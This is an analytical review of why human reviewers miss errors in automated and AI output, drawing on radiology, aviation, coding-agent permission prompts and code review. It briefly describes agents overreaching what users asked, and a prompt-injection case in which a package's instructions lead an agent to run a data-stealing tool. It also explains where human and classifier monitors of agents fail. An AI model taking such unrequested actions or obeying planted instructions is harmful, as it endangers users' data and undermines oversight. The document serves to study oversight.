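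The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have hidden the effect rather than created it. But people who know they are being tested may also try harder. In an earlier laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. They measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on the criterion, and their later reanalysis found changes in confidence consistent with a criterion shift. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Expertise helps a reviewer recognise an error, but it doesn't seem to stop them from wanting more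 evidence when errors are rare.

### Complacency

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. For some participants, the system always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied.

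Averaged across the groups, the automation failed equally often in both conditions, so the rarity of failures cannot explain the gap. People seem to have watched less because the automation behaved consistently, and to have kept watching when it changed. The gap disappeared in a second experiment, in which watching the gauges was the only task, so complacency seems to depend on having something else to do. An engineer who reviews an agent's pull requests between pieces of their own work is closer to the situation in the first experiment than the second.

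Relying on AI advice can have a similar effect. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on AI systems that gave them answers than on systems that supported their reasoning. When the advice later became wrong, those who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. It suggests that organisations should test reviewers both on their first day and after weeks of good output, when reliance has had time to build.

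### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, was mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works, where an operator might watch a control system for months and then have to take over in an emergency. Manual skill fades without use, so the operator would be out of practice just when the task was unusually hard. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

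She also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, a person cannot check that decision properly in real time. They can only judge whether it looks acceptable. The same difficulty arises when someone has to approve a large code change in five minutes because an AI system wrote it in two.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses the problem of practice in a formula based on work by Singh and colleagues. People learn from the cases in which the AI fails, while their skill erodes whether it fails or not. The smallest share of cases that they must work on to keep their skill steady is

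h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning from failures and γ the rate at which skill erodes. Suppose learning is ten times as fast as erosion. People then need to work on half of all cases if the AI fails in one case out of ten, and on 91% if it fails in one out of a hundred. The model assumes that people learn nothing from correct outputs. When people learn something from them, but less than they learn from failures, the required share is lower but still rises as the AI improves.

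### Following a wrong answer

Reviewers who have the skill to spot an error can still miss it once an AI system has suggested an answer. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

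| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. *The Institutional Window* cites the inexperienced readers' results as evidence that checking an AI suggestion makes judgement worse. That is probably true here, but nobody rated the same images without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy the suggestions caused.

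Experiments with language models have had similar results. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored about 85%. Training evidently did not fully protect them from the errors, though the trial could not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

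People accept a wrong suggestion more readily when rejecting it takes more effort. In 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more of the wrong suggestions than those who did not. An organisation that asks reviewers to fix whatever they reject may therefore see fewer rejections even if the work is no better.

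Reviewers can also correct an AI more than they would correct a person. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded the same student work with the same suggested grades. The researchers told some experts that the suggestions came from an algorithm and others that they came from a human grader. When a suggested grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the expert raised it more if they thought it came from an algorithm. Parker reports that the "equity gap" was 22% larger in the algorithm group.

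Parker's article is a news report in a general outlet, so it is weaker evidence than the paper itself. It also doesn't establish that the experts corrected the algorithm too much, since they may have deferred too much to a human colleague. But it counts against assuming that people always defer to machines. Experts may be more willing to intervene in grading because they can form their own opinion of an essay and feel entitled to it. An inexperienced radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow may not have a firm enough opinion to challenge a machine's suggestion.

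### Paying someone to look

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying people to overcome these tendencies and check carefully becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument. Checking takes effort, and when errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all of that effort on outputs that were already correct. The pay needed to keep them checking therefore rises sharply.

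A small example based on the basic model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows why. In this model, an AI makes an error with probability p, and a reviewer who checks catches it with probability q. Suppose a check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a fixed sum for each item that turns out to be correct.

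A reviewer who approves everything unseen still earns that sum whenever the AI was right. Checking adds to their earnings only when the AI made an error and they catch it, which happens with probability p × q. For checking to be worth the effort, the payment per correct item, w, must be large enough that

p × q × w ≥ $2

So if errors become ten times rarer, w has to become ten times larger. The table shows the result for 1,000 items.

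| AI errors | Errors caught by a careful reviewer | Payment needed per correct item | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | $25 | $24,500 |
| 10 | 8 | $250 | $249,500 |
| 1 | 0.8 on average | $2,500 | $2,499,500 |

The reviewer's effort is worth $2,000 in every row. The employer pays the rest because it cannot tell a careful approval from a careless one.

Some payment schemes have less of this problem. If the employer instead paid a bonus for each caught error, total pay would average $2,000 in every row. But in the bottom row the bonus would have to be $2,500 per error, and a reviewer who carefully checked all 1,000 items would have a 45% chance of earning nothing. Reviewers would also have a strong reason to report trivial faults as serious. Paying for each check would avoid both difficulties, but only if the employer could verify that the checks took place.

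Threatening to dismiss reviewers who miss an error also gives them little reason to check when errors are rare. With one error per 1,000 items, skipping a check would cause an avoidable miss only once in 1,250 items. The example leaves out professional pride, which may keep many people checking anyway. Wharton's summary warns that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails. It says a rational organisation might rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, delay adopting it, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers engaged.

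### When less checking is rational

It would be wasteful to check a nearly perfect system as closely as a poor one. Evans and colleagues think people's response to rare targets is probably adaptive in most situations, because it usually makes sense to want strong evidence before believing something unlikely, but they doubt it is adaptive in medical screening.

The reviewer in the earlier worked example catches 80% of errors when 5% of items are faulty. If the AI improves until only 1% are faulty, and a missed error is still about twelve times as bad as a false alarm, the signal detection formulas give a much stricter best cut-off for rejecting an item. At that cut-off, the same reviewer would catch only about 53% of errors, but they would miss about 5 errors per 1,000 items instead of 10 and wrongly reject about 20 sound items instead of 95. A lower hit rate can therefore be part of a better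 outcome, and a manager who saw only the hit rate would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

Whether to check an item at all depends on the error base rate (p), the chance that a check catches an error (q), the harm from a missed error (L) and the cost of a check. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > cost of the check

Suppose again that a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If one internal memo in a hundred contains a mistake that costs $20 to fix, checking each memo saves an average of 16 cents, which is less than the check costs. But if one code change in a hundred contains a pricing error that would cost $50,000, each check saves an average of $400. Even if only one change in 10,000 contained such an error, the check would still save $4. Greater reliability justifies less checking only if the possible harm is small enough, and some harms, such as a missed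 haemorrhage, are hard to express in dollars.

The objection also assumes that the person deciding whether to check bears the harm of a missed error. Suppose the only consequence for a reviewer who misses a pricing error is an awkward meeting, which they would pay $100 to avoid. With one error per hundred changes, a check is worth 80 cents to them and $400 to the company. It is then rational for the reviewer to skip the check, even though this is costly for the company, which is why Bastani and Cachon attribute the problem to incentives rather than laziness.

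Reviewers also need a reasonably accurate idea of how often the system fails. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), workers decide how hard to work based partly on what they believe the AI can do, and those beliefs can be wrong. If an AI's error rate falls from 4% to 2% but its reviewers relax so much that they catch 50% of errors instead of 80%, the share of faulty items that gets through rises from 0.8% to 1%.

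An average error rate can mislead too. A coding agent may be excellent at building web pages and poor at implementing tax rules, so checking both equally would waste time on the web pages and miss mistakes in the tax rules. Wharton's summary recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones. That works only if reviewers can tell which kind of task they are checking.

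In a related objection to research on complacency, the psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure does not prove that an operator was complacent, because someone who divides their attention sensibly among several tasks will still miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that the operator looked less often than an ideal observer would have. In the flight simulator, for example, looking away from the gauges to steer may have been reasonable.

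Reviewers of AI output can't easily work out how much they should check, because they also learn the error rate by checking. A reviewer who stops opening files finds no errors and may take that as further proof that the system is safe. If an update then makes the system worse, the reviewer can't notice until somebody else discovers the damage.

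## How people approve the actions and code of AI agents

A developer using a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Nearly all the commands awaiting approval are harmless, and refusing one holds up the developer's work. People tend to miss rare errors under these conditions. The largest study of how many dangerous commands people approve comes from a company that sells a coding agent.

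### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a study it published in August 2026, when it announced that a classifier would replace most permission prompts by default. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran if they did.

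The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
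| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a human to the classifier would have raised the hit rate by only about half a percentage point.

The testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, blocking 5% of them compared with 15% of those it caught. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. However, these testers had also been answering the routine prompts. Someone who saw only the few commands that a classifier was unsure about might look at them more carefully.

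Testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, and it is not unique to AI. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure.

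But fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the testers' poor performance. If all of them had blocked 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, still far below 937. Most testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it. Some may have brought a habit of approving commands from their everyday work, and others may not have understood the command.

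### How far to trust the result

Anthropic commissioned the study and had a product to support with it. The counts may still be right, but this makes the undisclosed details more important. Anthropic does not say who wrote the dangerous commands or how many different ones there were. If the people who built the classifier also chose the commands, they may have picked the kind it detects best.

The artificial setting could have distorted the result in either direction. Testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer who did might have read the prompt more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also encountered a dangerous command once in a single session. If such commands are much rarer in ordinary work, the prevalence effect could make real users even less likely to notice one.

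The fall from 17% to 5% may not show that testers became less careful as they answered more prompts, because Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the vendor picked its position at random, the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late should have been similar. If it always appeared after half an hour, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, and they might have blocked only 5% at the start too. Even with a random position, the groups could differ somewhat, because only testers with long sessions can reach a 51st prompt.

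Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the study compares different people at different points and cannot show whether any one person got worse. Anthropic gives no group sizes. If 100 testers saw the command late, a 5% block rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

The testers' false-alarm rate is also missing, so nobody can tell whether they failed to flag problems because they couldn't recognize them or because they needed strong evidence before flagging anything. Anthropic published both error rates for the classifier in March 2026. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

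In most of those misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. Human approvers should have an advantage here because they know what they meant. But the testers in the August study were not working on their own projects, so they had little chance to use that advantage. The study also compared the classifier with how people typically click, a lower standard than the careful review that Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes.

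Anthropic supplements the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, a model grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose which mode to work in, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged classifier sessions more often for trivial reasons, that would lower the 2.4% figure without those sessions being any safer.

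Outside comment has been fairly favourable. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. In one attack he describes, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly steals data. A human approver would also have trouble spotting this attack, because the command looks routine.

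No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment, but a smaller independent study had a different result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email and purchases, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. An automated reviewer made those decisions for the second group. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

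Yan's counts imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with roughly 54% for the automated reviewer. Actions that the task required still went ahead at a high rate, so people weren't refusing everything. The contrast with 13.6% fits what is known about rare targets, because actions that deserved refusal were common in Yan's study, at 39%. The contrast could also come from the short session, or from prompts that described each action in plain language.

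The group that wrote rules blocked only about 40%, even though they saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful here, so the number of requests cannot be the only reason people approve bad ones.

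### What an approval rate can hide

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic suggests that an approval rate this high means many people approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

An override rate mixes justified rejections with needless ones:

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

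Here p is the error base rate (the share of requests that deserve rejection), H is the reviewer's hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Very different reviewers can reject the same number of requests. The table shows three who each reject about 3% of 10,000.

| Reviewer | p | H | F | Bad requests | Rejected correctly | Missed | Rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with some bad requests | 3% | 90% | 0.3% | 300 | 270 | 30 | 29 |
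| Careless, with very few bad requests | 0.1% | 14% | 3% | 10 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 300 |
| Careless, with some bad requests | 3% | 14% | 2.7% | 300 | 42 | 258 | 262 |

A manager who saw only that each reviewer approves 97% of requests could not tell them apart. Even knowing that 3% of requests are bad would not distinguish the careful reviewer, who misses 30 bad requests, from the one in the bottom row, who misses 258. Rechecking a sample of rejected requests would help somewhat, because about 90% of the careful reviewer's rejections were justified, compared with 14% of the other's. But it still wouldn't show how many bad requests either had approved.

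A fall in the override rate from 7% to 3% is just as ambiguous. Suppose that 7.5% of requests are bad, and that a reviewer catches 90% of them and wrongly overrides 0.3% of the good ones. The rate would fall by that much if the agent improved until only 3% of its requests were bad, or if the reviewer caught only 36% of the bad ones.

An override rate can expose carelessness when the error base rate is known to be high. Correct rejections cannot exceed total rejections, so

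H ≤ override rate ÷ p

If 10% of requests deserve rejection and a reviewer rejects 3%, that reviewer catches at most 30% of the bad ones. Nobody has published the share of Claude Code permission prompts that deserve rejection, so this calculation can't be done from the 97% approval rate alone. Anthropic avoided this problem in its experiment by planting a command known to be dangerous, which measures H directly.

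The people who answer the prompts may also have changed between March and August. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and many of these rules cover a whole programming language, which permits almost anything. An approval rate leaves out the requests that these settings let through, so the average excludes developers who have turned the prompts off, even though they override none of those actions.

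An approval does not necessarily show that the user wanted the action. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people decided partly by how risky an action was and whether it fitted the task, and that time pressure and trust affected how closely they looked. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue. An agent that learned from such approvals could gain permission for actions its user never considered.

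Rejections are also ambiguous. Someone may refuse a safe command because they have decided to solve the problem in a different way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish objections to a single action from objections to the whole approach. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those plans contain mistakes, but others are probably sound plans that the user wants to change. The higher rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad ones they would catch.

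### Checks that miss the defect

When a classifier approves an agent's individual commands, developers mostly see the agent's work as finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check such code. Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate programmers, completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could submit a solution only after it passed a set of automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

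The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task and visibly failed the checks in another. In the remaining task, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, so rarity cannot explain these misses. Participants had also completed at most five other main tasks, which left little time for a long run of good work to make them complacent. They had not skipped the checking either. The table shows how many participants reached each stage with a silent defect.

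| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The bottom row includes one fix in each round by someone who took a different route. The largest drop is between the participants who checked anything and those who checked something relevant. Many participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

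One task shows why such checks fail. The program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might a careful test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The reviewer has to think of testing refunds, then work out the correct total. Even then, in five tasks participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant.

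People who missed a defect usually did not realize it. In 34 of 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on average, for the task where they caught the defect. A manager could not use these ratings to compare reviewers, because people who generally rated themselves as more thorough had not checked more.

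Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it took to fix the defects they found.

Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant, though they did not check more often. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so they became better at finding defects but not at judging whether they had found them.

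A visible failure may also make people more careful, though the effect may be very short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six participants, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate of 39% can't be assumed to hold for other code, because success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task. Real projects are much larger than these exercises, and reviewers at work have other duties.

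### More code than reviewers can read

At work, the amount of code can limit how deeply people review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

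Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of that increase. A more cautious estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is a gain of about 1.5 times. Whatever the cause, each reviewer's load doubled, because the number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

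| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Any automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Naito's limit on reviewer time would predict this.

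A missing comment is only a rough sign of a shallow review. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing wrong, or the automated reviewer may already have raised the same point. A comment doesn't prove that the review was thorough either, since it may only be about a variable's name. Still, reviewers with twice the load probably don't read every change they approve without comment as closely as before.

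The decline does not seem to come from people approving AI-written code in particular with less scrutiny. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. After the target was set, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. However, Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster than human-only ones and received fewer comments and reviews. In the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of changes were AI-written by the end, so a fall in human review was bound to affect mostly AI-written code.

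The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly, and it did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. It should have risen if less human review had let through many serious defects that engineers noticed and undid, so He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The lost human reviews may also not have been catching many such defects, or automated reviewers may have caught them instead.

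The revert rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because it depends on people noticing the problem. Roughly,

revert rate = share of changes with a defect × chance that someone notices × chance that they undo the change

Suppose 4% of changes contain a defect, engineers notice half of those defects, and they undo half of the changes where they notice one. The revert rate is 1%. If defects double to 8% but engineers notice only a quarter of them, because fewer people have read the code, the revert rate is still 1%. The revert rate would also not reflect a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or code that works but is hard to change later.

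Engineers may also repair a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues looked for this by counting bug fixes that the same developer opened in the same part of the company's code within one or two weeks. Developers opened more fixes after AI-written changes, but their new features increased by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check misses repairs made by a colleague or made a month later. He and colleagues also compared developers with their own earlier output. They estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer opened about 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Without the company's records of reported faults, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that reviewers had let through.

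## What review time can and cannot show

Most review software records when a person opens an item and when they decide on it, so organisations can easily collect review times without knowing which items were faulty. These times are hard to interpret, because a reviewer may be quick through skill or carelessness, and slow through care or confusion.

### A model of speed and accuracy

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. In this model, someone choosing between two answers, such as "faulty" and "sound", gathers evidence bit by bit. The evidence is noisy, so the running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the correct answer. The person chooses an answer when the total reaches that answer's boundary.

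The drift rate, v, is how fast evidence for the correct answer builds up. It is high when a skilled reviewer looks at an obvious error, and low when the reviewer is tired or the error is subtle. The distance between the boundaries, a, is how much evidence the person wants before giving either answer. If they start midway between the boundaries and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

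accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(va ÷ 2)

The term tanh(va ÷ 2) equals the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Every answer ends at a distance of a ÷ 2 from the start, in the right direction if it is correct and in the opposite direction if it is wrong. The average distance towards the correct answer is therefore a ÷ 2 multiplied by the difference between the two shares, and dividing it by the drift rate gives the average time.

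The table compares three imaginary reviewers. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Reviewer | v | a | Correct decisions | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 |

Ben is four times as fast as Anna and just as accurate, because he picks up evidence quickly enough to stop early. Carla is the slowest and the least accurate, but a manager who took long reviews as a sign of care would praise her and warn Ben.

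All three would still be less accurate if they hurried. If Anna settled for half as much evidence (a = 1), her decision time would fall to 0.23 and her accuracy to 73%. If she instead required twice her original amount (a = 4), she would be right 98% of the time but take about two and a half times as long as she did originally. So the model predicts that the same person will do worse when rushed, but not that fast people do worse than slow ones. It also predicts that a person will be slower and less accurate on harder items. The radiologists who took longer and made more mistakes after a night shift fit this pattern, since fatigue could have lowered their drift rate.

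These formulas assume that the reviewer has no expectation either way. A reviewer who knows that errors are rare would start closer to "sound". Suppose Anna starts only a quarter of the way from that boundary to the other, and 5% of items are faulty. A standard extension of the model then gives these results:

| | No expectation | Expects sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 88% | 64% |
| Sound items wrongly rejected | 12% | 3% |
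| All decisions correct | 88% | 95% |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Anna becomes faster and is right more often, but she misses three times as many errors. Someone who tracked only her speed and overall accuracy would not notice the problem.

Researchers built the model for choices between two answers, typically made in about a second. Someone reviewing a report chooses what to read, looks up sources and makes many small judgements, so it would be a mistake to convert these numbers into minutes. The reasoning still applies to longer reviews, because their length also depends on how well a person works and how much evidence they want.

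### When people have to hurry

In 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested whether radiologists make more errors when they work faster. They measured the normal reporting time of five radiologists, then gave each 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis to report at that speed and 12 of similar difficulty to report twice as fast. The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

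The difference is about 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 30. That interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent although the same five people read them all. In a 2015 interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to an average workload. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a broader criticism by Muroff and Berlin, who found that many articles on the topic rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. They accepted this for a pilot study but objected to applying the results to all radiology practices.

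Another reason not to use the study against naturally fast readers is that it made people read faster than they normally would. In the model, this is like making Anna settle for less evidence. Someone like Ben, who always works much faster than Anna, may miss no more than she does. The study is better evidence against giving radiologists twice as many scans in the same number of hours.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, which has programmers record their time and the defects they find. The developers reviewed their own work. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers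 found nearly two-thirds of design defects and more than half of code defects.

The developers chose their own speed, so those who read slowly may also have been more careful in other ways. But we can use the rate of 200 lines an hour to estimate how long careful review could take. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which would raise the reading time at that rate from about 10 minutes to 18. Each reviewer's load also doubled, so reading everything at that rate would have required roughly three and a half times as many hours per reviewer, if the median is a fair guide.

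AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends a much higher limit of 500 lines an hour, based on a comparison of reviewers' speed with the number of defects they found per line. A reviewer who finds few defects in a quick review may have missed them, or the code may have been clean and therefore quick to read. Kemerer and Paulk avoided this problem by measuring the share of defects removed. An organisation that applied either limit to AI-written code would be assuming that its defects take as long to find as those in human-written code.

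### A minimum time for colonoscopy

If people miss more when they hurry, a minimum review time might help. Doctors have tested this idea extensively in colonoscopy. The doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The time spent on this second step is called the withdrawal time, and experts had advised at least 6 minutes.

Barclay and colleagues studied 12 experienced gastroenterologists in *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006). When there was nothing to remove, the doctors' withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged at least 6 minutes found growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3% of the people they screened, while faster doctors found them in 11.8%. The slower doctors also found advanced growths in more people (6.4% compared with 2.6%).

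The gap is large, but it is between different doctors. As NEJM Clinician pointed out, longer withdrawals might improve detection, or they might simply be a sign of a more thorough doctor. In the second case, making a hasty doctor take a few more minutes would do little to improve detection.

In *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008), Sawhney and colleagues studied an institution that required all 42 of its endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, to spend at least 7 minutes withdrawing the scope. Over 23,910 colonoscopies, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%. The number of polyps (growths of any kind, including adenomas) found per examination was initially 0.48 and did not increase, either overall or for polyps of any particular size.

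This is surprising. If time alone explained the gap in Barclay's study, a rough calculation suggests that bringing the remaining 35% of examinations up to the minimum should have raised detection by about a quarter, from 0.48 polyps per examination to about 0.6. The comparison is inexact because the studies used different cut-offs and counted different growths, but an increase of that size would probably have been visible in so many examinations.

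Some other attempts worked better. Barclay's own group set a target of 8 minutes, with 2 minutes for each segment of the bowel, according to NEJM Clinician. Barclay told HealthDay that detection then rose dramatically among all the group's physicians. *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tseng and Chou, 2009) also reported a benefit, based on the records of a single endoscopist. Neither result came from a randomised comparison. The doctors in Barclay's group had also just seen how much their detection rates varied, which may have motivated them to look harder.

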